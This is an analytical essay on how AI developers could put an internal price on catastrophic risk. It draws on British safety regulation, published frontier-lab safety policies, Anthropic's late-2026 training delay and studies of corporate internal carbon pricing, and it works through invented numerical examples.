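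HSE's inspectors can also demand a company's calculations and reject them. METR has found serious gaps in Anthropic's risk assessments, but it can't order the company to add a safeguard. HSE also decides when a precaution that a few careful companies take has become good practice for all of them. It doesn't enforce the precaution until it has evaluated it, and a company that voluntarily adopted a stricter standard may go back to the ordinary one. No AI regulator decides when a precaution has become standard, so a careful developer's competitors can avoid paying for the same safeguards.

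The burden of proof is the part of the British system that needs the least data. Under UKOPA's guidance, a company that can't tell whether a safeguard is worth its cost should not use that uncertainty as a reason to leave it out. An AI developer could adopt this rule today, but it would apply to almost every safeguard against an AI catastrophe, so the developer would still need rough estimates to decide which to pay for first.

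## Using a risk charge in an AI developer's decisions

A risk charge can change what a developer does only if someone with the power to stop a release has to consider it. The leading developers currently make release decisions under published safety policies. None of these policies includes a price on risk, but Anthropic's comes fairly close to calling for one.

### How developers decide now

From 2023 until early 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relied mainly on fixed limits. It defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required, and it committed Anthropic to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards. The limits also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached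 a level, because doing so could mean expensive safeguards or a pause.

Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Version 3.4, from July 2026, keeps this requirement, which Anthropic calls a risk-benefit determination.

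The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses most of Anthropic's directors. Both bodies must approve the report if marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead, that is, if the executives rely heavily on the argument that other developers' models are already dangerous.

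The policy does not define "a major role", but a risk charge could provide a test. In the earlier example of five developers with equally weak safeguards, each had a marginal charge of zero and an absolute charge of $284 million. If releasing the model were worth $100 million, its value would exceed the marginal charge but not the absolute one. The case for release would then depend on the marginal argument, which would count as a major role, so the board and the trust would have to vote.

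A risk charge would also apply more often than the present determination, which is made in Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports. Each report covers all of the company's public models together, and Anthropic does not publish one with every release. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the rule about weighing benefits is part of the Risk Report.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely more on their capability thresholds. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its "High" level, and also during development if the model reaches its "Critical" level. An internal advisory group reviews the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Before Google DeepMind releases a model that has reached one of its critical levels, a company body must judge the risk acceptable.

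In Europe, the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which all three companies have signed, requires developers to write their own criteria for deciding when a risk is acceptable. They must define risk tiers by what their models can do and leave a safety margin, and they may add numerical estimates. If a model fails the criteria, the developer can't proceed until it has reduced the risk.

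A price would fit most easily into Anthropic's policy, which already requires executives to weigh benefits against risks. Under the threshold systems, it would mostly help a company decide whether to do more than is required.

### Pricing a four-week delay

Suppose that four more weeks of safety work on a finished model would cost the developer $500 million in lost profit. The work would cut the probability of an event that kills a million people by 1 in 10,000. (These numbers, like the others in the examples below, are invented.)

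The delay prevents 100 expected deaths. At $14.2 million each, the charge for releasing now is $1.42 billion, so the company should delay. If the work cut the probability by only 1 in 100,000, the charge would be $142 million and the company should release now.

The break-even point is the cost of the delay divided by the value of the loss:

$500 million ÷ (1,000,000 × $14.2 million) = about 1 in 28,000

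The break-even reduction in risk is often more useful to executives than the charge itself, because they can disagree about the exact reduction as long as they agree on whether it is larger or smaller than 1 in 28,000. The break-even still depends on the value per death. At the OECD's global average of $2.7 million, it would be about 1 in 5,400, so if the delay reduced risk by 1 in 10,000, it would pass only if the company used a higher value.

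Four weeks may also be the wrong length. Testers usually find the worst problems early, so later weeks are likely to reduce the risk less. Here is one way the total reduction of 1 in 10,000 could be divided among the four weeks, each assumed to cost $125 million.

| Week of delay | Fall in probability | Value at $14.2 million per death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 in 100,000 | $710 million |
| 2 | 3 in 100,000 | $426 million |
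| 3 | 1.5 in 100,000 | $213 million |
| 4 | 0.5 in 100,000 | $71 million |

The company should stop after three weeks, because the fourth costs $125 million and is worth $71 million. The four-week total alone does not show that the last week is a net loss.

The calculation should also include the benefits of an early release. If the model would save ten lives a week by helping doctors, each week of delay costs another $142 million. The third week of delay then also costs more than it is worth, so the best delay is two weeks.

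Anthropic's argument about less careful competitors can also be quantified. If a delay lets such a competitor win customers or set the pace, it adds some risk, which the company should subtract from the risk the delay removes. The four-week delay is worth $500 million as long as the added risk is below about 6.5 in 100,000. A company that cites competition as its reason for releasing should be willing to say that it thinks the added risk is higher than that, and explain why.

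A developer can also pay to find out more before it decides. Suppose a different model has a 1-in-5 chance of a serious flaw. The flaw would add 1 in 10,000 to the probability of the million-death event, and fixing it would take the full four weeks. The expected charge for releasing now is a fifth of $1.42 billion, or $284 million, which is less than the $500 million cost of the delay, so an immediate release looks better.

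But the company could spend one week looking for the flaw, and use the other three only if the testers find it. If they always find it when it exists, the expected cost is

$125 million + (1/5 × $375 million) = $200 million

which beats both of the other options. If they would miss it half the time, the expected cost rises to about $305 million, and the company should release immediately. It is an uncomfortable result, since it means that a company with poor testers has less reason to test. The better response would usually be to hire better testers before the next model is ready.

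### Safeguards and computing power

The same method works for deciding whether to buy a safeguard. Suppose a new filter costs $30 million a year to run and another $20 million in lost sales because it sometimes refuses harmless requests. It lowers the annual probability of the million-death event by 5 in a million, which is worth $71 million. The company should buy the filter because this benefit exceeds the $50 million total cost.

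A second filter with the same costs might catch only a few attacks that the first one misses. If it lowers the probability by another 1 in a million, it is worth $14.2 million and fails the test. A company that followed the British rule of gross disproportion, with a factor of 10, would buy it anyway. The analysts have to estimate the second filter's effect with the first one running, because estimating each filter's effect alone would count many of the same attacks twice.

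Dividing computing power is harder, but the charge could matter more there. A developer has a limited number of chips and can use them to make models more capable or to study how to make them safe. Suppose each block of computing time would produce $15 million of profit if it went to capability researchers and nothing if it went to safety researchers. A developer that considered only these figures would give every block to the capability researchers.

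Now suppose that the capability work would also raise the probability of the million-death event by 1 in 2 million, and that the safety work would lower it by 1 in a million. The capability work is worth $15 million minus a charge of $7.1 million, or $7.9 million. The safety work receives a credit of $14.2 million, so the company should give it the block. The company should keep moving computing time to safety until the next block would be worth the same for either kind of work.

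Nobody can measure those two probabilities well. Testers can examine a model before its release, but research affects models that don't exist yet. Some safety research also makes models more useful and speeds up the competition. I expect a charge on research to work better as a way to make executives state their assumptions than as a formula for allocating chips.

### Pricing dangerous research into grants

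The closest precedent comes from biology. Some laboratories make viruses more transmissible or more deadly to learn how a natural pandemic might start. If one of these viruses escaped, most of the victims would have nothing to do with the research. In *Beyond Risk-Benefit Analysis* (2016), Owen Cotton-Barratt, Sebastian Farquhar and Andrew Snyder-Beattie proposed adding the expected cost of such accidents to the price of the research grant. A laboratory could buy insurance against the harm, or independent assessors could estimate the expected damage and set the charge.

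The funder would then decide whether the science was worth its full price. This divides the work sensibly, because research funders know how to compare the value of experiments but have no special skill in estimating the odds of a pandemic. The charge is also hard to ignore, because a funder with a fixed budget that pays for a dangerous experiment has less money for everything else, much as a division does when it pays an internal fee.

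The size of the charge is hard to settle because experts' estimates of the risk can differ widely. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of this work in one laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths. At $14.2 million per death, the charge would be between $28 billion and $20 trillion, which no funder would pay. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who did such experiments, replied that the work would start a pandemic far less often than once in 33 billion years. Even if a pandemic killed 1.4 billion people, the charge at that rate would be only about $600,000 a year.

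So the price would either end the research or hardly affect it, depending on whom the funder believed. Starting in 2017, the US government instead sent the riskiest proposals to an expert review panel. In May 2025, the president ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous experiments of this kind while officials wrote a new policy.

An AI developer could copy the fixed budget by deducting risk charges from each research division's funds. But it would lack the separation between the people who want to do the work and the people who pay for it, unless someone outside the division set the charge.

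### When a limit works better than a price

Before his work on fat-tailed climate losses, the economist Weitzman compared prices with limits in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). He considered how a central authority should control an activity when it doesn't know how much the activity is worth to the people doing it. A company faces the same problem when headquarters sets the safety rules and a product division knows the market.

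Suppose the division can make a model more capable in small steps that each add 1 in 100,000 to the probability of the million-death event. The expected harm from each step is $142 million. Headquarters expects the tenth step to be worth $142 million to the business, and each later step to be worth $10 million less than the one before. It can charge the division $142 million per step or forbid it to take more than ten steps. If headquarters is right about the market, the division stops at ten under either rule.

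If each step turns out to be worth $100 million more than headquarters expected, the division continues to step 20 under the charge. That is the right place to stop, because the extra steps are worth more than the harm they cause. Under the limit, the division still stops at step 10, and the company gives up about $500 million of net benefit.

The limit does better than the charge if the harm rises steeply. Suppose that beyond step ten the model can help design new viruses, so each further step adds a risk of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. A division paying the old charge of $142 million per step still goes to step 20. The ten extra steps earn about $1.9 billion and cause $14.2 billion of expected harm.

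For straight-line changes in value and harm, Weitzman's result is

Advantage of a price over a limit = σ² × (b − d) ÷ 2b²

Here b is how quickly the value of each extra step falls, d is how quickly the harm from each extra step rises, and σ² measures how far headquarters is likely to misjudge the value. The price is better than the limit when b is larger than d, and worse when b is smaller.

Expected deaths rise in proportion to probability, so each additional 1 in 100,000 does the same harm as the last, at least while the total risk is small. This favours a price for catastrophic risk, but it may not always do so, because a company controls the probability only indirectly, through how capable it makes a model and whom it gives the model to. The probability could jump when the model learns to do something new.

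If the analysts recalculated the risk charge for every step, it would rise at step ten, and the division would stop there even without a limit. The argument for a limit is therefore strongest when the analysts can't tell where the risk jumps. An executive who thinks there is a dangerous threshold somewhere in the next few steps, but doesn't trust anyone to locate it, should prefer to stop early.

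The economist Robert Stavins identified another reason for limits in 1996, which is that the value of an activity and the harm it causes may rise together. This is quite likely with AI. A model that turns out to be unexpectedly good at biology will attract more paying customers and be more useful to terrorists. If each step is worth $100 million more than expected and also does $100 million more harm, the right number of steps is still ten. A limit of ten steps is therefore still correct, but a division paying the old charge will take ten steps too many.

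### A yearly budget for risk

A company can combine the two approaches by capping the total risk it adds in a year and letting its divisions compete for shares of that cap. The table shows five proposals, with risk measured in chances per 100,000 of the million-death event.

| Proposal | Profit | Added risk | Profit per unit of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to vetted businesses | $900 million | 1 | $900 million |
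| Release to the public | $1 billion | 2 | $500 million |
| Let the model run unattended for days | $600 million | 2 | $300 million |
| Loosen the filters for paying researchers | $400 million | 2 | $200 million |
| Skip the final round of testing | $100 million | 1 | $100 million |

With a budget of 5, the company approves the first three proposals. The best proposal it rejects would have earned $200 million per unit of risk, which is roughly the shadow price of the budget. The company values the harm from each unit at only $142 million, so it has set the budget slightly too low by its own valuation. With a budget of 7, it would also approve the looser filters but still reject the skipped tests. A charge of $142 million per unit would lead to the same decisions as a budget of 7.

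The two rules give different results when the business grows. If the divisions came up with another fifty profitable proposals, a company using only the charge would approve every one whose profit exceeded its charge, and its total risk would keep rising. With a budget, the total would stay at 7 and the shadow price would rise. The higher price would show executives that safety was becoming more expensive, and they would have to decide openly whether to raise the limit.

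A budget also gives divisions a reason to pay for safeguards. If the company kept its budget at 5, the division that wants looser filters could spend $300 million on a monitoring system that removes 2 units of risk elsewhere and still gain $100 million overall.

Choosing the total risk budget is the hard part. A budget of 7 in 100,000 a year would be 7,000 times the limit obtained by extending the British line for industrial accidents to a million deaths. Over ten years, that budget would add about 7 in 10,000 to the risk, and several developers with the same budget would add more. The company would also need numerical estimates for everything on the list.

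OpenAI's leaders have proposed a different kind of limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called in November 2026 for AI developers to agree on how intelligent their systems may become, with safeguards required before each increase. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the shared measure, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

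Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better predictions. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Perplexity is much easier to agree on than a risk budget because developers can calculate it with little effort and without estimating the odds of a disaster.

Perplexity is also a very indirect measure of catastrophic risk. Two models with the same perplexity could pose very different risks if one had strong filters and the other had been trained to run laboratory equipment. A limit on perplexity makes most sense as protection against a jump in risk that could come at an unknown point. Developers would still need another way to compare decisions that keep them below the limit.

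### Anthropic's delay in late 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said it might extend the delay if it had not made enough progress by January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

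This looks like a company paying to reduce catastrophic risk, so it ought to be possible to work out what price it paid. If a delay costs C and lowers the probability of an event that kills N people by Δp, a company that chooses it for the sake of those people must value each death at

V ≥ C ÷ (Δp × N)

Anthropic has published neither the cost, C, nor the reduction in probability, Δp. If the cost were $500 million and a catastrophe could kill a million people, reducing its probability by 1 in 1,000 would imply a value of at least $500,000 per death averted. A reduction of 1 in 100,000 would imply at least $50 million.

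The cost of the delay is hard to estimate because research continued during it and Anthropic could use the idle chips for something else. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had finished one round of training and would have spent the time refining those models anyway. In that case the delay might have cost very little. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

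Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, but Amodei announced several other things the same day and investors may have been reacting to those, so the rise doesn't show that the delay cost nothing. Shareholders clearly do get some of the benefits, because better security protects a very expensive asset from theft. To infer a price for other people's lives from the cost of the delay, an analyst would have to subtract whatever Anthropic would have spent on that security to protect itself.

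The only published estimate of the delay's effect comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group calculated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The figure is small because the company delayed one training run without stopping its research.

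Anthropic said it was using the six weeks to improve security and alignment before training began, so a gain of only two or three days counts less against the delay than it would if the purpose had been to buy time. If the extra work made the next model much harder to steal, the delay could have reduced the risk considerably without postponing anything. The forecast leaves out that effect, so it can't supply Δp.

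It is more useful for comparing the delay with another of Anthropic's measures. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

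On these estimates, the repeated 14-day wait produces several times as much delay as the six-week pause. A company with a price on risk would want to know what each costs, and might find that lengthening the wait is a better first step than postponing another training run. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks both this question and the 14-day offer are far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he dismisses the 14 days as hopelessly inadequate, having argued earlier that developers need to stop altogether. Someone who believes that the risk already exceeds any acceptable limit would reject the next step whatever price the company put on risk.

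According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. This would be a better decision to infer a price from because the models already exist, so the company can forecast the sales it is giving up and test how much its safeguards improve during the pause.

Even then, a single decision to delay gives only a minimum value per death, so an analyst also needs to know what the company refused to do. In the four-week example, a developer that accepted the third week paid $125 million to prevent 15 expected deaths, or about $8.3 million each. If it refused the fourth week, it declined to pay $125 million to prevent five, or $25 million each. Its price per expected death must lie between those two figures.

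Anthropic could publish this kind of information about its own choices. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has "at many points" given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. A list of those occasions, with the estimated cost and risk reduction for each, would give a lower bound on its implicit price. The same estimates for safety measures it considered and rejected would give an upper bound, though no company has an obvious reason to publish them.

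## What happened when companies priced their own carbon emissions

No AI developer has published the results of charging itself for catastrophic risk, so the closest evidence comes from companies that charge themselves for carbon dioxide. The problem is similar in that a company's emissions warm the whole planet, and most of the people they harm have no connection to the company. Internal carbon prices have also existed long enough for economists to check whether companies changed their behavior after adopting them.

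### How companies charge for a ton

Suppose a company needs a new boiler for a factory. Over its life, a gas boiler would cost $700,000 less than an electric one, but it would emit 2,000 more tons of carbon dioxide a year for 15 years. With a shadow price of $29 a ton, which the company uses in its analysis but doesn't actually pay, the gas boiler is treated as costing an extra $58,000 a year. Discounted at 7%, that is worth about $530,000 today, so the company still buys the gas boiler. At $49 a ton, the extra cost is about $890,000, and the company buys the electric one.

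With an internal fee, the factory pays for each ton out of its own budget after emitting it. The French bank Société Générale charged its business units €10 a ton from 2014 to 2021. With internal trading, head office caps the company's total emissions and gives each unit a share of the permits. A unit that can cut a ton for $10 can sell a permit to a unit that would have to spend $40 to cut one.

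*Integrating Climate Into Corporate Finance* (Lyu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of these schemes. It covers 2,024 listed companies that reported between 2014 and 2021 to CDP, an organisation that collects companies' environmental data. Of these, 697 had an internal carbon price. The table counts each company's price once for every year it reported one.

| Form of price | Yearly reports | Median price per ton |
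|---|---|---|
| Shadow price | 1,525 | $33 |
| Implicit price, from the cost of past emission cuts | 403 | $27 |
| Internal fee | 346 | $21 |
| Price of offsets bought from others | 157 | $15 |
| Internal trading | 40 | $21 |

Shadow prices outnumber internal fees by more than four to one.

The companies' average prices have a mean of $49 a ton and a median of $29. The mean is higher because a few companies, often ones with low emissions, use very high prices. Health care companies averaged about $117 a ton, while energy companies averaged $39. Even companies in the same industry can set and apply their prices quite differently. In 2021 Volkswagen used about $500 a ton, based on European penalties for high-emission cars, but applied it only to new cars sold in Europe. Ford used about $32, which followed the price in the European Union's carbon market.

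Most of these prices were too low to cover the harm. Yale University's charge of $40 a ton, introduced in 2017, was close to the US government's estimate at the time of the damage from one ton, according to Yale Daily News. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency adopted a central estimate of $190. The median company's price was below both estimates.

### Slower growth in emissions, but no overall fall

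Lyu and colleagues compared companies that had an internal carbon price with companies in the same country and industry that reported to CDP but had none. Direct emissions grew more slowly over the next two years at the companies with a price. Total direct emissions and emissions per dollar of revenue did not differ significantly between the two groups.

The difference in emissions growth is also very small, about 0.05 percentage points a year if the paper interprets its units correctly. A company that emitted a million tons and grew at the average rate of 0.23% a year would add about 2,300 tons the next year, while one with an internal price would add about 1,800. The one-year result barely passes a loose test of statistical significance, and the model explains almost none of the variation in growth between companies.

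Among the companies that had a price, those with higher prices had lower emissions per dollar of revenue a year later, but slightly higher total emissions. The paper overstates both results. Its text describes a 3.4% fall in emissions per dollar for each 1% rise in the price, but its published coefficients imply a fall of about 2% if the price doubles, and a rise of about 1% in total emissions.

Companies with an internal carbon price were also less profitable. Their return on assets in the next quarter was 0.05 percentage points lower than that of similar companies, compared with an average of 1.83%. Their operating margin was 0.4 percentage points lower (the average was 14%). The paper's introduction describes these as effects after one or two years, but the tables measure one or two quarters. Share returns were no different, so investors did not seem to mind.

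The size of the price had no detectable relation to profits. If the price had reduced profits by making these companies turn down profitable but dirty projects, a company charging $100 a ton should have lost more profit than one charging $5. The lack of a relation suggests that having a price is partly a sign that a company is spending money on climate in other ways, such as new equipment or more staff to report on emissions.

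Lyu and colleagues followed the same US companies over time and studied how they invested in their own divisions, which gives better evidence that the price influences decisions. After a company adopted a price, its more profitable divisions received relatively less investment. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in a division's return on assets was associated with a fall in investment equal to a quarter of the average.

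Measuring the shift per standard deviation of returns makes it look larger than it usually was. One standard deviation is 51 percentage points, because a few divisions had extreme returns. The middle half of divisions earned between about 3% and 16.5%, and going from the bottom to the top of that range reduces investment by only about 7% of the average. The data also don't include each division's emissions. The money may have gone from dirty divisions to clean ones, as the researchers suggest, but nobody has shown this.

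### Why comparing adopters with other companies can mislead

Suppose the board of a cement company decides to close its two dirtiest kilns. In the same year, the company adopts an internal carbon price, partly to explain the closures to shareholders. Emissions then fall. The company would have closed the kilns without the price, but in the data the price appears to have reduced emissions.

Companies choose whether to adopt an internal carbon price, and those that do differ from the rest. *External carbon costs and internal carbon pricing* (Trinks, Mulder and Scholtens, 2022) compared adopters with other companies between 2014 and 2017. Adopters emitted an average of 11 million tons a year, compared with 2 million for the others. They also scored 84 out of 100 for environmental performance, compared with 52. About half of the adopters already had operations under a government carbon tax or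 trading system, compared with 6% of the others.

Self-selection could also hide a real effect. A company may adopt a price because it plans to expand and expects regulators to notice. Its emissions would then rise after adoption, even if the price kept them from rising further.

Lyu and colleagues control for size, industry and past emissions, but they can't observe what a board had already decided to do. They also compare profits and emissions mainly between different companies, so lasting differences between adopters and non-adopters can look like effects of the price. Even the companies in their comparison group volunteered to report to CDP.

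Lyu and colleagues summarise earlier studies, which disagree about the effects of internal carbon prices. One study of American companies found that adopters' emissions fell by 15.7% relative to revenue. Another, covering 45 countries, found no significant effect across its whole sample. A study of 132 multinationals found that adopters became more profitable. Because the results vary this much with the sample and the method, a small average effect in one large study is weak evidence that the prices have much effect on their own.

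### Two claims of larger cuts

*Is internal carbon pricing an agent of change in the green transition?* (2026) reports a much more favourable result. It uses 741 yearly observations of 57 companies from 2009 to 2021 and finds that adopters reduced their total emissions "by 2.677 times" compared with their levels before 2014.

This can't be literally true, because emissions can't fall by more than their own size. The 2.677 is probably an amount of emissions in some unit that the abstract doesn't name, because it is exactly the sum of the study's reductions for direct emissions (2.351) and emissions from purchased energy (0.326). Ratios wouldn't add up like this, so the phrase probably doesn't mean that emissions fell to 1/2.677 of their earlier level, a cut of 63%. It isn't safe to read any of these figures as percentages.

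Comparing companies with their own past also captures the effects of everything else that changed after 2014, including much cheaper wind and solar power. According to the study, internal prices worked better in companies that had committed to renewable energy. The price and the commitment may reinforce each other, or the commitment may have caused most of the effect attributed to the price.

EDHEC Climate Institute's *Internal Carbon Pricing* examines whether companies' internal carbon prices are just greenwashing, or publicity about environmental action that isn't really happening. It uses CDP's 2016 survey, which asked companies whether the price had changed any business decisions and whether they expected to build it into their targets. It then compares these answers with the companies' direct emissions per dollar of revenue two or three years later.

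Publishing a carbon price did not predict a fall in emissions. There was weak evidence that reporting an effect on decisions predicted one, and building the price into business targets was a stronger predictor. This pattern is consistent with a price mattering only when managers have to act on it. But companies that had already decided to cut emissions may also have been more likely to set targets, so the result doesn't show whether the price caused the cuts.

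The measure of success was also lenient. It counted any fall in emissions per dollar of revenue, and a tiny fall counted as much as a large one. If a company's revenue grows by 20% and its emissions by 10%, its emissions per dollar fall by about 8%, so it counts as a success even though it is polluting more.

### Yale's experiment with buildings

A trial can avoid self-selection by having someone other than the participants decide who faces the price. In 2015, Yale's economists began a year-long trial of carbon charges on 20 buildings. They picked the buildings at random, according to The New York Times' *Yale Tries a Carbon Tax* (2017), so the results did not depend on which building managers cared most about the climate. Yale divided the buildings into four groups to test different versions of the charge, according to a teaching case from SESYNC, an American environmental research centre.

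The charges reduced energy waste significantly. Daniel Esty, one of the researchers, called the results "strong" and "robust". The way people saved energy makes this easier to believe. Some student halls encouraged residents to close their windows and gave prizes to those who saved the most. Some managers discovered they had been heating or cooling empty rooms, and others installed LED lights and motion sensors.

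Twenty buildings are enough to show that a charge can change behaviour, but not to rank four versions of it reliably. If the groups were the same size, each had five buildings. A new boiler that cut one building's energy use by 20% would then change its group's average by four percentage points.

In July 2017 Yale extended the charge to 259 buildings, which produced nearly 70% of its carbon dioxide emissions. It chose a version that returned all the money. Each building paid $40 a ton into a pool and received a refund based on how its energy use compared with the past. In simplified form, a building's net payment was

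Net payment = $40 × (e − b × E/B)

Here e is the building's emissions this year and b is its past level. E and B are the totals of e and b across all the buildings.

Suppose a building used to emit 1,000 tons and now emits 900, while all the buildings together have cut their emissions by 5%. At $40 per ton, it pays $36,000 and gets back $38,000, so it gains $2,000. If it had still emitted 1,000 tons, it would have lost about $2,000. Cutting one more ton saves the building almost the full $40, because one building barely changes the average. The buildings as a group lose nothing, which makes the charge much easier for their managers to accept.

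Yale later ended the refunds. It now puts the money into a central fund for large projects that reduce emissions, according to Yale Daily News' *Carbon Charge program set to fund climate initiatives*. The building in the example would pay $36,000 and get nothing back directly, but it would still save $40 for each extra ton it cut. The fund can also pay for projects that no single building could afford.

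After extending the charge, Yale reported further savings from shorter building hours and more efficient windows and boilers. These results are less informative than the trial's because most of the campus was paying the charge by then, which left few similar buildings for comparison.

A university is also an easy place to try this. Kenneth Gillingham, another of the researchers, told The New York Times that "people are excited to try new things" on a campus. A history department doesn't lose students to a competitor when it pays more for heating, but the head of an AI product who has to delay a launch may well lose customers. Yale's trial shows that people respond to an internal charge when they have easy ways to reduce it, but not how they respond when reducing it would mean giving up something they badly want.

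### BP's permits

The oil company BP piloted internal emissions trading in 1998 and extended it to the whole company in 2000. Its target was to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 10% below their 1990 level by 2010. BP announced in 2002 that it had already met the target, and by then it had ended the trading.

BP's permit price was a shadow price in the older sense, the value of relaxing a limit, so the company didn't have to estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. Lyu and colleagues describe the scheme as a sign that internal prices can support emission cuts, but note that BP had trouble setting the number of permits and keeping the price stable.

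BP probably met its target so early because the cuts were cheap. John Browne, its chief executive, said the programme had created about $650 million of value, mostly by eliminating leaks and waste. BP could sell gas that it no longer leaked or burned off. Trading may have helped managers find these savings, but a firm order from the chief executive might have led to many of the same ones.

An AI developer using the yearly risk budget described in the last section would have trouble setting quantities, as BP did. If it handed out shares of a total risk and then had to change the total halfway through the year, the price of a share could jump, and divisions that had planned around the old price would complain.

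### Microsoft's fee and its AI data centres

Microsoft is the most relevant case because it is a large AI company that has charged its divisions real money for their carbon emissions since 2012. By 2020 its fee was $15 a ton for direct emissions, purchased energy and business travel. That year it also began charging for the rest of its supply chain, at a lower rate.

In 2020 Microsoft promised that by 2030 it would remove more carbon than it emits. It then built data centres quickly, largely for AI. In 2025 it reported that its total emissions had risen by about 23% since 2020, while its energy use had grown by 168% and its revenue by 71%. Most of the emissions came from suppliers, including those that made the concrete, steel and computer chips for the new data centres.

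The growth in Microsoft's emissions doesn't show that the fee failed, because emissions might have been higher without it. They grew far more slowly than energy use, partly because Microsoft bought a lot of clean electricity, which the fee helped pay for. Emissions per dollar of revenue fell by about 28%, which researchers using that measure would count as a clear success.

But the fee did not stop Microsoft from building the data centres, partly because it was small. At $15 a ton, a company that emits 15 million tons a year would pay $225 million, which is less than 0.1% of Microsoft's revenue of about $245 billion in the year to June 2024. A fee this small can lead a manager to choose cleaner concrete, but it is unlikely to change the mind of an executive who thinks the company's future depends on building quickly.

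For an AI company facing a risk charge, buying another filter is a small decision, like choosing cleaner concrete for a data centre. Postponing the release of a major model is a large one, more like not building the data centre. Evidence that an internal fee changes small decisions doesn't show that it would change large ones.

### Whether internal prices follow outside ones

Companies may set internal carbon prices mainly because they expect governments to charge them for their emissions one day. The usual evidence is Bento, Gianfrate and Aldy's *National Climate Policies and Corporate Internal Carbon Pricing*, which uses 380 internal prices from 2015 to 2017 to test whether companies based in countries with a carbon tax or trading system set higher ones.

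Countries with carbon prices also tend to have different kinds of companies, so a simple comparison could mislead. The researchers estimated how likely each company was to be based in such a country, given its size, industry and board, and the country's income, institutions and environmental attitudes. They then compared companies with similar estimates. Internal carbon prices averaged about $48 a ton at companies in countries with a carbon price and about $22 at the matched companies elsewhere, a difference of about $27.

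The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of $11 and a 95% interval from about $5 to $48. It also comes from a very selective group, since only about 140 of the 1,249 companies in the 2016 survey disclosed a price. The difference was only about $16, with an interval that includes zero, for companies that earned at least three-quarters of their revenue at home, even though national policy should matter most to them. Perhaps multinationals use one price everywhere and set it to suit their strictest market.

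Trinks and colleagues used a better measure of exposure: whether a company had operations under a carbon tax or trading system, rather than where it had its headquarters. Exposed companies were 10 to 13 percentage points more likely to have an internal price, a large difference when only 12% of the sample had one. But they did not set significantly higher prices. The two studies therefore support the $27 figure less strongly than the claim that outside policy leads companies to adopt an internal price.

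Government policy can also discourage companies from setting an internal carbon price. Lyu and colleagues found that after the United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris climate agreement, American companies became about 12 percentage points less likely to have an internal price than similar companies elsewhere. But they found no significant effect when Britain wrote its net-zero target into law and Canada introduced a federal carbon price for industry, both in 2019. Companies may have needed longer to respond or may have already expected these policies.

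Many companies say their internal prices are forecasts. Hyundai assumed that carbon would cost about $30 a ton at first and $100 by 2050. Shell tests its investments against estimates of future carbon costs in each country. Forecasting would explain why the average internal price in Trinks and colleagues' data was $34 when an EU carbon permit cost less than €10. Another possibility, noted by EDHEC Climate Institute, is that some companies don't use the prices they disclose, an accusation New York State made against ExxonMobil.

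Expected regulation can't fully explain why companies adopt internal carbon prices. About half of the adopters in Trinks and colleagues' data had no operations under an outside carbon price. Larger companies and those with better environmental ratings were also more likely to adopt an internal price, which the researchers attribute to visibility and pressure from investors and others. Still, a large share of internal carbon prices are estimates of what the company itself will have to pay, not of the harm it does to other people.

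An AI developer that set its price this way would arrive at a very low number, because no government charges developers for adding to the probability of a catastrophe or has announced a schedule for doing so. The developer could include the costs it expects from lawsuits and new rules, but these would leave out most of the deaths. To account for those, it would have to voluntarily charge itself for harm it does not expect to pay for, which many companies with carbon prices have not done.

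### A ton has a meter

Yale calculated each building's charge by converting its energy use into tons of carbon dioxide and multiplying by $40. If the charge had no effect, the next year's energy readings would show it.

An AI developer cannot measure its catastrophic risk the way a company can measure its carbon emissions. Suppose an internal fee lowers the annual probability of a catastrophe from 3 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. With or without the fee, the company will almost certainly see no catastrophe in the next decade. Even 100,000 years of records would contain about two catastrophes instead of three, a difference too small to distinguish the fee's effect from chance.

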